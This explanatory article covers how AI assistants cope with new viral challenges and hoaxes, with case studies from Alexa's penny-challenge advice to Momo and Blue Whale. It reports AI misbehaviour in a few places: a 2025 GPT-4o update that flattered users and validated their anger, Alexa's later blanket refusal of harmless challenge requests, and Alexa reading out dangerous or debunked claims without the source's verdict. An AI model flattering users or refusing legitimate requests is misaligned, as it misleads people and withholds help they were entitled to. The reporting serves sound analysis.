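# How AI safety rules keep up with new viral dangers and hoaxes

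## What goes wrong when a danger is newer than the model?

An AI assistant learns from material collected up to a certain date. Dangerous stunts, scares about stunts and hoaxes can spread across social media within days, and parents, teachers and children soon ask assistants about them. An assistant whose training data does not cover the subject may fail to recognise a real threat or repeat a report of one that does not exist. Both problems predate current AI models, and an early case involved a smart speaker.

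### The Alexa penny case

On 26 December 2021, Kristin Livdahl wrote on Twitter that her ten-year-old daughter had asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge, and that Alexa had suggested a stunt with a coin and a live electrical plug. According to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*, the two had been copying exercises from a physical education teacher on YouTube, and the girl wanted another. Livdahl shouted at the speaker, her daughter said she was too smart to try it, and nobody was hurt. The stunt, which press reports call the penny challenge, can cause electric shocks and fires.

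Alexa had introduced the text as something it "found on the web" and named the site, Our Community Now, a Colorado organisation. The page was a warning to parents, published in January 2020, according to The Jerusalem Post. Our Community Now called the stunt "stupid" and "disturbing", as quoted in The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge*. Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug* reprints the passage, in which the words "do NOT attempt this" come two sentences after the point where Alexa stopped reading.

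So the warning was nearly two years old, and the assistant had information about the danger. It had found a page by people who understood the stunt, but it left out their judgement of it. A newer source would not have helped, which suggests that connecting an out-of-date model to the web is not always enough to fix the problem.

Amazon's first public reply asked Livdahl to send details through a link. When other users objected that the company already had all it needed, a representative repeated the request, by mistake to somebody else. Two days after her post, Livdahl received an email saying that customer relations staff were working with the developers. Amazon then told the BBC that it "took swift action to fix" the error as soon as it became aware of it, and that it had updated Alexa to stop such recommendations. The fix seems to have blocked harmless challenges as well as dangerous ones.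 When 92.9 NIN published *Amazon Alexa Apparently Suggested That a Family Take Part in a Dangerous*, Alexa no longer offered any suggestion to people who asked for a challenge, so a child who wanted another harmless exercise on a rainy day would have got nothing. This is usually called over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

In 2021, Alexa turned speech into text, identified the user's request and, when it had no answer of its own, read out a passage from the web or an answer submitted by another customer. Amazon has since replaced that design with Alexa+, which runs on large language models. These models learn from very large amounts of text and compose their own answers. Alexa+ is now open to all customers in the United States (Amazon, 2026). Amazon's account of the engineering describes a router that picks a model for each request,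 techniques for tying answers to outside sources, and agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other outlets. Such a system can process a whole page, including any warning on it, before it answers. But Amazon concedes that language models can answer the same question differently each time and sometimes make things up, which the old system did not do.

Recognizing that a user is a child remains a weak point. ConnectSafely's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids* found that the children's mode deflected a sensitive question that the adult version answered in detail. Outside that mode, Alexa assumes the user is an adult, so it would treat a ten-year-old at the family speaker as one unless her parents had changed the settings.

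### What a company can change, and how quickly

A current assistant has several parts, and its developer can alter some of them in an evening and others only over months.

The training data is the slowest to change. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when that data ends, and moving it requires retraining, which means running some or all of the training again and putting the resulting model into service. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for *GPT-6 Astra* in its documentation and put the model on the European market four months later, on 3 September. The cutoff is less exact than it looks. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company's web crawling ran to about May 2026 and that it collected some other data as late as 6 August.

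Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a shorter gap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a June 2026 cutoff and a release on 1 September. But the gap grows for as long as a model stays in use, and Anthropic promises not to retire this one before September 2027, when its data will be fourteen months old. Newer releases do not always help, since Fable 5.2 and the three other current models in Anthropic's *Models overview* have the same June 2026 cutoff.

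Small, cheap models can lag much further. When Fable 5.1 came out, the smallest model in Anthropic's comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a cutoff of February 2025, a year and a half earlier. Anthropic recommends its Haiku line for high-volume work such as classification, so a filter that has to catch new dangers may run on the oldest knowledge in the range. (Haiku 5.5 has since closed that particular gap.)

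The February date is what Anthropic calls a "reliable" cutoff, the point up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. The data covers the five months between the two dates, but patchily. A scare from such a period could appear in the data as alarmed first reports without the later corrections, which may be worse than not appearing at all.

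Safety training comes after the main training. The developer starts from a safety policy, the written rules on which requests and content a model or its filters should refuse, limit or handle with care. The developer then trains the model to give answers that follow the policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for GPT-4o. Staff first trained the model on examples of ideal responses. They then had it answer many prompts, scored the answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Before a launch, they ran test sets, had experts try the model by hand and released it to a small group of users. OpenAI shipped five major updates this way in about a year.

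That account was prompted by an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. No test that could block the launch had measured this. Some of the expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because the numbers looked good. New dangers pose a similar problem, because a pre-launch test covers only what somebody thought to test, and nobody can write a test for a stunt that does not exist yet.

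The same episode shows how quickly an operator can change the next part, the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the operator places ahead of every conversation with an assistant. OpenAI finished releasing the faulty update on a Friday and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began going back to the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because a better version already existed, but no earlier version will have more information about a brand-new danger.

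Anthropic uses system prompts to tell its models about events they missed. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, briefly describes a government order that took two of the company's models offline in June, and adds that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". Another line corrects outdated information that could hurt someone: it replaces the name of an eating-disorder helpline that has permanently closed.

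The programmer Simon Willison keeps an archive of Claude's system prompts (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). It shows that Anthropic sometimes rewrites a prompt without releasing a new model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, got a revised prompt three months after its first. Anthropic also adds instructions that it does not publish, so outsiders can only partly see how quickly the rules change.

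Safety classifiers are models, separate from the assistant, that label text or images as allowed or not allowed under a safety policy. For example, Anthropic offers the same model as Claude Fable 5, with safety classifiers, and as Claude Mythos 5, without them. When the classifiers catch a request to Fable, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic has tuned them cautiously and acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests, though they act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biology, but Anthropic doesn't name stunts among them. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, or use a classifier that takes its rules as text each time it runs, which is known as policy-as-prompt.

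Web search can give a model new information without the model being updated. The system fetches pages, which may be only minutes old, and passes them to the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval. But a name that appeared yesterday may be a data void, a search term for which little reliable material exists yet. The penny case also shows that a system can mishandle even a sound page.

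### Challenges, hoaxes and exaggerated trends

A challenge is an act that people film or report and dare others to repeat, as they did in the 2014 ice bucket challenge to draw attention to the disease ALS. A hoax challenge is a supposed challenge with no evidence that anyone organised it or took part in it as described. One example is Momo, which Nieman Lab noted at the time was being reported as fact by local media in the United States. An exaggerated trend is a real act by a few people that is reported as widespread.

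The penny challenge probably belongs under the last heading. The Washington Examiner mentions several viral videos from January 2020 and at least two incidents in Massachusetts that led to charges of attempted arson. Alexa read from a page whose headline, partly reproduced by 9to5Mac, described kids "Doing the Unthinkable!" There may have been many more incidents, but two hardly support a claim about kids in general.

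Official definitions differ a little from these. *Harmful online challenges and online hoaxes* (2021), the Department for Education's guidance for schools in England, defines a hoax as "a deliberate lie designed to seem truthful". But intent is hard to establish, and most people who forward a false warning believe it. According to Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, a report that TikTok commissioned in the same year treats hoaxes as a subcategory of dangerous challenges. That grouping is risky for an AI system because hoaxes and real challenges call for opposite responses.

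Most challenges are neither dangerous nor false. TikTok surveyed more than 10,000 teenagers, parents and teachers in ten countries, and Alexandra Evans, its head of safety policy for Europe, published some of the results in *Helping our community stay safe while having fun on TikTok* (2021). Asked about a challenge they had recently seen, 48% of the teenagers called it safe and another 32% saw some risk but still thought it safe. Another 14% described it as risky and dangerous, and 3% as very dangerous. Only 0.3% said they had taken part in one they considered very dangerous, but that would still be 3,000 young people in every million. The company has an interest in low figures, and teenagers are not the best judges of which challenges could be fatal.

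### Two errors that pull against each other

A system can miss a real danger, or it can treat a false one as real. The Department for Education's advice shows why caution does not protect against both errors. The department tells schools to address a real challenge directly if children are taking part and may be hurt, perhaps speaking only to the age group at risk. But it advises against naming a hoax or issuing direct warnings about it, because the publicity exposes children to frightening material they would otherwise never have seen. Evans reports that 31% of teenagers who had come across hoaxes about self-harm felt some negative effect.

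The right response to a real danger is therefore harmful when the story is a hoax, and vice versa, yet a school or company must choose before it knows which it faces. A lower threshold for raising an alarm will flag more real dangers but also more rumours. Only better evidence about the particular story reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, so the department tells schools to check the facts with a trustworthy source, such as a professional helpline, before they say anything.

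### One name, three failures

Suppose an invented name, the "marigold challenge", starts to circulate in November 2026 among users of a model whose training data ends that June.

The model may have no information about the name. If it says so, little harm follows, and Anthropic tries to get Claude to do this through an instruction, quoted by Willison, to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026 would" when talking to someone from the present. The trouble starts when the model guesses. A child who asks how to do the marigold challenge may get a cheerful, made-up answer even if the challenge is dangerous. A worried father who writes that it has put children in hospital may get agreement even if the story is a hoax, because the model has no information to check his claim against.

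Suppose instead that "marigold challenge" used to mean a contest among gardeners. The model will then give the child advice on seeds and sunlight and wish her luck, and the misunderstanding will go unnoticed. Outdated training data can also lead a model to reject current facts. Willison describes a line in the prompt for Claude 4.6 that named the president of the United States, because without it the model would deny that he held the office. Anthropic dropped the line once a newer model's training data covered the inauguration. Hashtags can also take on a dangerous meaning after starting out harmless. Evans gives the example of #FoodChallenge, which people commonly use to share recipes, and explains that TikTok alerts its safety staff when rule-breaking content under such a tag suddenly increases. The alert has to depend on what people post because the tag's name doesn't change.

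The third possibility is that nobody has taken part in any marigold challenge, but the model finds a dozen web pages warning about it and repeats them as fact. Assistants have repeated false claims even from pages written to debunk them. In October 2024 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2024) found that the older version of Alexa was giving users false claims and naming Full Fact as the source. Asked whether the recent Northern Lights were natural, Alexa answered that a research facility in Alaska had generated them, a claim Full Fact had checked and rejected. The charity thought Alexa had probably read the box at the top of the page that states the claim and skipped the verdict beside it. On other questions, including one about the ingredients of a painkiller, Alexa quoted the verdict correctly. Amazon said it was working on the problem, and later that day the charity could no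 longer reproduce the errors. The fault looks much like the one in the penny case nearly three years earlier, when the assistant also repeated what a page was discussing and left out what its writers had concluded.

Adding a line to the system prompt could fix the first two failures overnight, if someone at the company had heard of the marigold challenge and knew what it was. If that person had believed a rumour, the line would add the false report to every conversation with the operator's authority behind it.

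## Which reported challenges turned out to be real?

Before adding a line about a new challenge to a system prompt, developers must decide whether to believe the reports, and knowing how earlier reports turned out can help. Some of those earlier cases certainly involved children who were harmed, but showing that a social media trend led to the harm is usually much harder. Staff at a hospital or poison centre can see what happened to a child, but they often have only a relative's account of why.

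### The choking game

Young people who play the choking game restrict their own or a friend's breathing for a brief high, which can cause brain damage or death. The practice predates video apps. In February 2008, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the first attempt at a national count, which found at least 82 deaths since 1995 (CDC, 2008). Of those who died, 87% were boys, and most were between 11 and 16.

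The agency took this count from news reports. Its study, *Unintentional strangulation deaths from the "choking game" among youths aged 6-19 years* (2008), explains that no standard public health dataset recorded deaths from the practice. According to HealthDay's *'Choking Game' Turned Deadly for 82 Youths*, the researchers also used two choking game awareness websites, but counted a death listed there only if a news outlet had also covered it. The Newtown Bee reported that the researchers thought 82 was probably too low because death certificates do not separate the choking game from similar accidents.

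A count taken from news reports also depends on what reporters notice. The researchers found at most three deaths a year from 1995 to 2004, then 22 in 2005, 35 in 2006 and nine in the first ten months of 2007. Four in five of the deaths occurred in those last three years, 2005 to 2007. The researchers could not tell what caused the rise. The practice may have spread, or reporters may have learned its name and begun to ask about it.

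The 2008 count ends about a decade before TikTok reached most of its users. It shows that the act can kill without a short-video app to spread it, but not whether such an app has since made it more common. Newspapers and bereaved families now often call the same act the "blackout challenge", and some families have sued TikTok over deaths they attribute to the challenge. Those suits allege a link to the app, which can't be tested with the 2008 count.

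### Laundry packets in 2018

Poison centres provide better evidence. Their staff advise callers about poisonings and log the substance, the person's age and whether the contact was deliberate. In January 2018, teenagers were posting videos of themselves biting into laundry packets, the small dissolving pouches of liquid detergent. HCA Midwest Health (2018), citing the national association of poison centres, reported 39 cases of teenagers deliberately swallowing detergent from packets in the first 15 days of the year, compared with 39 in all of 2016 and 53 in 2017. Vogt (2018) reported 86 cases after three weeks, which is nearly thirty a week, up from about one a week in 2017.

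The comparison is valid because the centres were already logging deliberate cases before the videos became popular. The association, now called America's Poison Centers, also describes a trend of teenagers swallowing the contents on purpose and uploading the footage. Centre staff recorded that a teenager had done it deliberately, but not who or what had prompted it. Even so, cases rose so much within weeks, while videos of the same act were circulating, that it is hard to doubt social media played a part in many of them.

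The effect of the warnings is less clear. Stephen Kaminski, the association's chief executive, said the trend had grown since its first alert "despite repeated warnings". Publicity may have prompted calls from worried parents who would otherwise not have rung, or it may have given more teenagers the idea, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

Small children were a much larger group than teenagers throughout. The Rocky Mountain Poison & Drug Center (2018) counted 10,796 accidental exposures to the packets among children under six in 2017, about 30 a day and roughly 200 for every deliberate teenage case that year. An exposure is a reported contact with the product and does not always involve an injury. If the 2017 rate continued, small children still outnumbered the teenagers by about seven to one in the first three weeks of 2018.

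A study in *Pediatrics*, described by Medical Xpress (2019), found the same pattern over a longer period. It counted 72,947 calls about laundry packets from 2012 to 2017, 91.7% of them about children under six. Calls about that group fell modestly after a 2015 safety standard, while calls about older children and adults rose, so some of that increase came before the January videos. The teenage challenge was real, but an assistant that treated laundry packets mainly as a teenage dare would overlook most of the people at risk.

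### The Benadryl challenge

Benadryl is a common brand of diphenhydramine, an allergy medicine that can cause seizures, heart problems and death in overdose. On 24 September 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration warned of a "Benadryl Challenge" on TikTok and told health professionals that it "is occurring among teens". As evidence, FDA (2020) cited news reports of teenagers who had gone to emergency rooms or died after taking part. The agency said it was looking for further cases and would update the public, but its notice gives no result.

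Four days later, Dawson (2020), in *The FDA has issued a warning against the TikTok ‘Benadryl challenge’*, found little evidence of a widespread trend on TikTok, though she accepted that the challenge had led to three hospital admissions and reportedly one death. The FDA had by then urged TikTok to remove the videos, so some of the evidence may already have been removed. The warning also allowed journalists to cite a federal agency for a claim that the agency had taken from the press.

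Misuse of the drug has grown since then. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Intentional Benadryl Misuse* (2026) reports that before 2020 the state's poison centre received almost no calls about people under 25 intentionally misusing it. Calls then rose steeply, mostly about 15- to 19-year-olds. The department links the rise to the arrival of the challenge.

However, the pandemic began the same year. *Suspected Suicide Attempts by Self-Poisoning Among Persons Aged 10–19 Years* (Farah, Rege and colleagues, 2023) reports that the national rate of these suspected attempts, with any substance, was 30% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Distress among young people could therefore account for some of the growth in diphenhydramine cases. It probably cannot explain all of the growth in Minnesota, where calls rose steeply from almost none, much more than a general 30% rise would produce.

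Timing is also the main evidence in a study that Noelia Swymeler of the University of Oklahoma and colleagues presented to the American Academy of Pediatrics. HealthDay's *AAP* (2025) summarises it. The researchers collected 413 reports of harm from diphenhydramine among people aged 10 to 25 between 2013 and 2024. The yearly total was as low as seven in 2013 and 2016, and reached 62 in 2020 and 73 in 2023. After April 2020, which the study treats as the start of the challenge, several months had more reports than the researchers had forecast.

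Dawson, though, dates the challenge to July of that year, and April was early in the pandemic. The summary also gives a range of 0 to 16 reports a month before the dividing line and 2.13 to 6.63 after it. The second range includes fractions, so it cannot be raw counts, and readers cannot compare the two periods month by month.

#### The 2026 figures

The Washington Poison Center's *Significant increase in youth diphenhydramine overdoses* (April 2026) reported that cases among 13- to 19-year-olds in Washington State rose from 32 a month in 2025 to 52 a month in the first quarter of 2026. It noted that young people take the drug both to get high and to harm themselves.

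National figures followed in June, when America's Poison Centers' *Health Advisory* (2026) reported 10,068 teenage cases involving diphenhydramine in 2024 and 13,284 in 2025. That was a rise of 31.9%, while teenage cases involving any substance rose by only 5.1%. In the first five months of 2026 there were 6,179 teenage cases in which diphenhydramine was the only substance, more than double the number in the same months of 2025. The annual totals also include cases involving other substances alongside diphenhydramine, so comparing 6,179 with 13,284 would understate the growth.

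The advisory suggests that the increase "appears to be driven by" teenagers trying to get high rather than by accidents with medicine. Its own numbers fit this explanation poorly. It links 13.2% of the 2026 cases, or about 816, to intentional abuse. But if cases more than doubled, they rose by at least 3,090 from a year earlier. Even if no teenager had abused the drug in early 2025, abuse would explain only about a quarter of the increase. Some of the other cases were probably self-harm, which the advisory does not mention. Staff may also have recorded some abuse under another category, since they depend on what a frightened teenager or parent tells them.

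The advisory mentions social media only as something for the public to be aware of, but ABC News' *Amid social media challenge, calls to poison centers for Benadryl among teens* (2026) put it in the headline. Readers who saw only the headline could easily conclude that the challenge had caused the rise in calls.

#### Deaths with an uncertain cause

The Connecticut Office of the Child Advocate's *Diphenhydramine and Safe Storage* (2026), dated 10 June, confirmed that three children in the state had died of apparent overdoses in two months. When journalists asked whether a TikTok challenge was responsible, the office replied that it "cannot confirm such a connection". It told parents to store all medicines out of reach and pointed them to mental health services. ABC News included the lack of a confirmed link in the headline of *3 Connecticut children die from apparent diphenhydramine overdoses*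 (2026). The storage advice is right whether the children had followed a dare, meant to harm themselves or made a mistake, so the office could give it without first settling the cause.

A 15-year-old girl in Oklahoma also died that summer. In *Oklahoma Father Warns Parents After Teen Dies Following ‘Benadryl Challenge’*, Chintapalli (2026) reports her father's claim that she died attempting the challenge. He also said she had taken the drug to get high, which teenagers can do without any challenge. Braddish, in *US teen declared brain dead passes away after viral Benadryl TikTok challenge*, states her participation as a fact. The father may well be right, since he knew his daughter and may have seen her phone. But the several articles that appear to confirm the link all rely on one family's account, so they are not independent confirmations.

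Headlines can also overstate what their articles report. *שני אתגרי רשת קטלניים* ("Two deadly online challenges"; גפן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, covers the Oklahoma girl, who was still in hospital at the time, and a 12-year-old boy who choked to death at school in Yonkers, New York. Police were investigating whether the boy had been attempting a food challenge, but the article stresses that nobody had established this.

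### Burns from heated NeeDoh toys

NeeDoh toys are squeezable and filled with gel. They can burst when heated and spray hot gel on whoever is holding them, and the manufacturer, Schylling, warns buyers not to heat them. In January 2026, a nine-year-old boy from Plainfield, Illinois, heated one and burned his face and hands. His hospital, Loyola Medicine, described the case in *Nine-year-old burns himself after learning of TikTok trend involving popular sensory toy* (2026).

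His mother told Good Morning America that he got the idea from a friend, though videos of people heating the toys were also online. According to CP24 (2026), the friend had tried it without getting hurt. The friend may have got the idea from TikTok, directly or through somebody else, in which case the hospital's headline is fair. But children also passed dares to each other long before they had phones, and a burn unit has no good way to tell whether a dare came from TikTok or from the playground.

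The injuries are well documented. CBS News' *Mother warns of TikTok trend involving Needoh cubes* reported that Loyola had treated four patients with such burns within a couple of months. CP24 also describes a published medical case report on a teenager with second-degree burns, whose authors urge social media companies to act earlier on dangerous trends. A case report is good evidence of an injury, but doctors usually have to rely on the patient's account of why it happened.

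In July, two girls aged four and eight from Floral Park, New York, went to a burn unit in serious condition. ABC7 New York's *Nassau County officials warn of TikTok challenge with dangerous consequences for kids* (2026) cites the county fire marshal on their injuries and presents them as part of the "NeeDoh challenge". The article does not explain where the girls got the idea. A four-year-old seems unlikely to have taken up a TikTok dare herself, though an older child might have done so beside her. By then TikTok was showing a warning to anyone who searched for the trend.

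Squishy toys can also overheat when no one is attempting a challenge. ABC7 New York's *Hot cars can cause squishy toys like NeeDohs to become burn risks* (2026) reports doctors' warnings that a car in summer can create a similar danger. Counting every burn from these toys as a result of the TikTok challenge would therefore include some ordinary accidents.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had received multiple reports of injuries by mid-July, according to KIRO 7's *TikTok trend of microwaving NeeDoh cubes sends kids to hospitals* (2026). In August the commission repeated its burn warning in a notice about counterfeit squishy toys, *Consumer Safety Alert* (2026). The notice focuses on the product, for which the commission has records, so the commission doesn't have to estimate how popular a video is.

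Children have burned themselves by heating these toys, and the videos exist. It is still uncertain whether this was a widespread challenge or an exaggerated trend, because a few burn patients and an unspecified number of reports do not show how many children tried it.

### TikTok's survey

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking young people directly. The consultancy Praesidio led the 2021 research that TikTok commissioned. In *What are dangerous online hoaxes and challenges*, a page on the Welsh government's education site, Hwb, Praesidio says the research combined survey data, academic research and the views of an international panel of experts. In the survey, 0.3% of teenagers said they had taken part in a challenge they considered very dangerous, which is the figure Evans reported.

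That figure comes from very few people. If half of the 10,000 or so people surveyed were teenagers, about 15 of them gave that answer. Evans gives no margin of error, but for a random sample of that size the range would be roughly 0.2% to 0.5%. A few teenagers who misread the question or answered as a joke could noticeably change the result. The survey also could not include teenagers who had died or were in hospital.

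The wording probably matters more than the sample. In an Ohio survey that HealthDay mentions in its article on the choking game, 11% of 12- to 18-year-olds said they had played it at some point, as did 19% of 17- and 18-year-olds. The 11% figure is more than 35 times TikTok's 0.3%, for a single activity. The surveys are years apart and cover different places, so the gap doesn't measure TikTok's error. But teenagers who have played the choking game with friends may not think of it as an online challenge or as very dangerous, and the 0.3% leaves out those who misjudge the risk.

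Self-report works better for the questions about hoaxes, because only the teenagers know how they felt. But the 31% figure for hoaxes about self-harm does not show how serious the negative effect was or how long it lasted.

### Why nobody knows the base rate

How much to trust a checker who says a new alarm is real depends partly on the base rate, the share of all alarms that concern a real danger. Nobody knows this rate. Suppose a checker gives the right verdict nine times out of ten, on real and false alarms alike. If the base rate is 10%, then out of 100 alarms the checker will correctly accept nine of the ten real ones and wrongly accept nine of the 90 false ones, so half of the accepted alarms will be false. If the base rate is 50%, only one in ten accepted alarms will be false.

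The evidence above cannot show how often reported challenges turn out to be real. TikTok's survey measured a share of teenagers, not of alarms. The choking game, laundry packets, Benadryl and NeeDoh are on record because people got hurt, so they are little help in estimating how often an alarm comes to nothing. A fair count would also have to include false alarms, such as Momo and Blue Whale, an alleged online game said to push teenagers towards self-harm. Nobody appears to keep a full list of these, and a scare that fades within a week may leave little more than some worried posts in a parents' group.

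Even with a list, the challenges would be hard to count. The choking game has had several names, and officials have warned about the Benadryl challenge years apart, which might be one alarm or several. The answer also depends on what "real" means. All four cases in this section are real in the sense that the act can injure someone, but so are most challenges involving physical stunts. If "real" means that many young people were copying a dare from social media, only the laundry packets have figures that come close to showing it. An assistant can therefore be confident that heating a sealed toy full of gel is dangerous while having almost no idea how many children are doing it.

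## Why do false trends spread through warnings?

Police forces, schools and newspapers warned parents about Momo and Blue Whale even though the stories came with no figures from hospitals or poison centres. Many people first heard the stories through those warnings. Most people who passed them on meant well. Since the 1960s, sociologists have studied such moral panics, in which the public reacts to a supposed threat out of proportion to the evidence for it.

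### Moral panic theory

In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen (1972) examined the British alarm over the Mods and Rockers, youth groups involved in disturbances at seaside resorts between 1964 and 1966. In his account, a panic begins when people see a group, event or condition as a threat to society's values. The mass media describe it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand against it, and experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The threat then fades from view or gets worse. Cohen called the people the public sees as the threat "folk devils".

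Cohen borrowed the idea of amplification from Wilkins, an earlier writer on deviance. In this process, people punish a minor breach of the rules, and the rule-breakers, now cut off from everyone else, seek each other's company. They come to think of themselves as outsiders and break more rules, which brings more punishment. Cohen did not think this was inevitable. He also used natural disasters as a model, but saw an important difference in that a warning about misbehaviour, unlike a flood warning, can cause more of what it warns about, and so lead to more warnings.

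There is little evidence for that last step. *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008) points out that, if the theory were right, Mods and Rockers should have begun to see themselves as the warring factions in the newspapers, and that this proved hard to show. In his introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen called the link between panics and folk devils the weakest in the book. The pattern in how the press and public reacted was much clearer.

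Cohen's 2002 introduction describes a case in which people came to treat a guess as fact. After two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler near Liverpool in 1993, the trial judge said he suspected violent videos might be part of the explanation. The press soon reported that one boy's father had rented a particular horror film, which the boys "may" have watched. Scotland's largest video chain burned its copies. Four months later, a senior police officer revealed that checks on the family homes and rental lists had found no sign that anyone had watched that film or anything like it.

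Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later set out five criteria for a moral panic:

- concern about the behaviour of some group
- hostility towards that group
- consensus that the threat is real and serious
- disproportion, meaning more concern than a realistic assessment would support
- volatility, meaning that the panic erupts suddenly and may subside just as quickly

Four of these describe the reaction, and a real danger could produce all four. Only disproportion separates a panic from a sensible alarm, and judging it requires information about the threat from outside the coverage. A hundred articles expressing worry give an AI model evidence that people are worried, but they don't show whether the worry is justified.

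### Poisoned Halloween sweets

Many American parents fear that strangers will hand their children poisoned sweets at Halloween. As a graduate student, the sociologist Joel Best doubted that anyone did this, and his friends were outraged. He later worked out a way to check.

In the Stats + Stories podcast episode *No One is Poisoning Your Kids' Candy, Trust the Numbers*, Joel Best describes how he searched 25 years of coverage, starting with 1958, in the main newspapers of the three largest American cities. For two of the papers, he read the 1 to 3 November issues on microfilm. He counted a report as a case only if it named a town and specified what was wrong with the Halloween sweets. He found few such reports, and none in which a stranger's treat had killed or seriously injured a child.

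A lack of newspaper reports is evidence against such deaths only if the papers would have covered them. Best could test this with the case of a Texas father who murdered his son with poisoned sweets, apparently expecting people to blame a stranger. All three papers covered it, although it happened far from their cities. If the papers had a nine in ten chance of picking up any such death, and strangers had killed three children, the chance of the papers missing all three would have been one in a thousand. The argument is weaker for minor injuries such as a cut lip, which newspapers might never report.

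Best also followed up on the stories and found that a few deaths first blamed on treats had other causes, such as a relative's drugs. The corrections could appear days later, deep inside the newspaper. *Halloween Sadism* (Best, 2008) lists these deaths along with his original data. He has kept updating the research, which now covers more than 50 years, and still has no documented case of serious harm, though he says he cannot prove it has never happened.

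The fear has persisted despite Best's findings. In a 2011 poll, 24% of parents with young children worried about poisoned treats. CBS News' *Child receives tampered Halloween candy in Pennsylvania as police investigate* (2026) reports that police in Bristol Borough urged parents to check their children's sweets this year after a report of tampering. That report may prove genuine, but Best recalls an earlier Pennsylvania case in which the children admitted faking the evidence when police questioned them.

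### Momo

*Momo's Back*, by DFRLab, a group that researches online disinformation, traces the 2018 wave of the Momo story to a photograph of a frightening Japanese sculpture posted on Reddit on 10 July. The same day, phone numbers with Japanese, Colombian and Mexican codes began to circulate, mostly among Spanish speakers, with teasing invitations to call them. Their WhatsApp accounts used the sculpture as a profile picture. By 11 July, people were posting videos of apparent conversations with "Momo", and a Mexican website had already identified the sculpture and suggested that the whole thing was a sick joke.

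Somebody had set up accounts to scare people, so part of the story was true. But nobody has shown that Momo gave children a series of orders ending in suicide, which was the claim that alarmed parents. Police in the Mexican state of Tabasco warned of such a risk on 12 July, while Spain's national police told the public not to believe the claim, but neither force published any evidence. Police sources in Argentina and Colombia later suspected a link with several young people's deaths, but the authorities never confirmed one.

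Magid's *Dire warnings about children dying because of apps and games* cites Austria's Safer Internet Centre, which by September had called Momo a hoax and advised people to block and delete the messages. The story took off in Britain five months later.

Full Fact's *The “Momo challenge” is an online hoax fuelled by media coverage* (2019) traces how the hoax spread in Britain. On 20 February 2019, the Manchester Evening News published a story based on a mother's comment in a local Facebook group. According to The Conversation, she had seen no evidence of the game herself, but had looked it up online after her son heard rumours at school. The Mirror followed within hours, and the Sun, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star followed the next day.

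On 25 February the Police Service of Northern Ireland issued a warning about Momo that cited "media reports" as its evidence and acknowledged that nobody had made an official report to the police. A local branch of the force also wrote on Facebook that hackers were behind Momo and wanted personal information. The BBC then reported, under a headline about police advice, that police believed hackers were responsible. The police and the press were now citing each other, although neither had found a child who had played the game.

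Schools passed the story on to families. Some forwarded a factsheet that presented Momo as real, citing "recent reports". The factsheet came from National Online Safety, a company that sells training to schools. Some schools held assemblies about it. One parent told Full Fact that their son had never heard of Momo before his school's assembly and came home believing people on the internet would try to make him do something dangerous at night.

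Coverage peaked within days. The Mirror published at least 30 articles in three days, most of which repeated the same descriptions. On 28 February Kim Kardashian shared a warning with her 132 million Instagram followers, and YouTube replied that it had no recent evidence of videos promoting the challenge. DFRLab found claims that somebody had inserted the sculpture into a children's cartoon on YouTube. It also found footage said to come from that cartoon, but the footage did not tell children to kill themselves.

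Phippen and Bond, two British professors who study technology and society, count nearly 35,000 searches for "momo" by the end of that week, a rise of 45,000% on the previous seven days. If both numbers are right, there were only about 78 searches the week before, which is very few for a word that also means a popular dumpling. The figures therefore probably come from a limited group of users rather than the whole web, but they still indicate that interest surged after the warnings.

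Charities and several newspapers then explained that there was no good evidence for the challenge, as did Full Fact on 1 March. The BBC rewrote its article and called Momo a hoax in the headline. But many of the debunking articles still showed the sculpture's face, so the correction could frighten a child who had missed the scare.

### Blue Whale

In Blue Whale, an earlier story with much the same plot, unseen organisers supposedly set teenagers a series of tasks that ended in suicide. Magid quotes an expert at Bulgaria's Safer Internet Centre who called it a "sensationalist fake" that Russian media had started in May 2016. The expert said several Russian politicians then blamed Western intelligence services or Ukrainian nationalists for it. In 2017 the story spread around the world, with headlines attributing more than 130 teenage deaths to the game. The Conversation found little verified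 information behind these claims.

Collier (2021), in *9 things that make viral hoaxes challenging*, recalls searching the web widely for reliable sources when people were still calling Blue Whale a suicide game. Her best source was Georgi Apostolov, head of the Bulgarian centre and a former journalist, who knew Russian media and politics well. She argues that suicide prevention experts were necessary but not enough, because they do not necessarily know how the media work.

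A third scare, about a supposed game called Deleted, shows how a death can become linked to an online group. In 2018 The Sun connected the death of an 11-year-old in Moscow with forums of that name. Apostolov looked into the case for Magid. The boy reportedly belonged to 17 groups on the Russian social network VKontakte, two of them called Deleted, but the network had 22,000 groups with that name, some with well over 100,000 members. Among so many members, some will die for reasons unrelated to any group. The Blue Whale figure would have the same fault if it came from counting young people who had died and belonged to certain groups. Collier also notes that Russia's teenage suicide rate was already very high.

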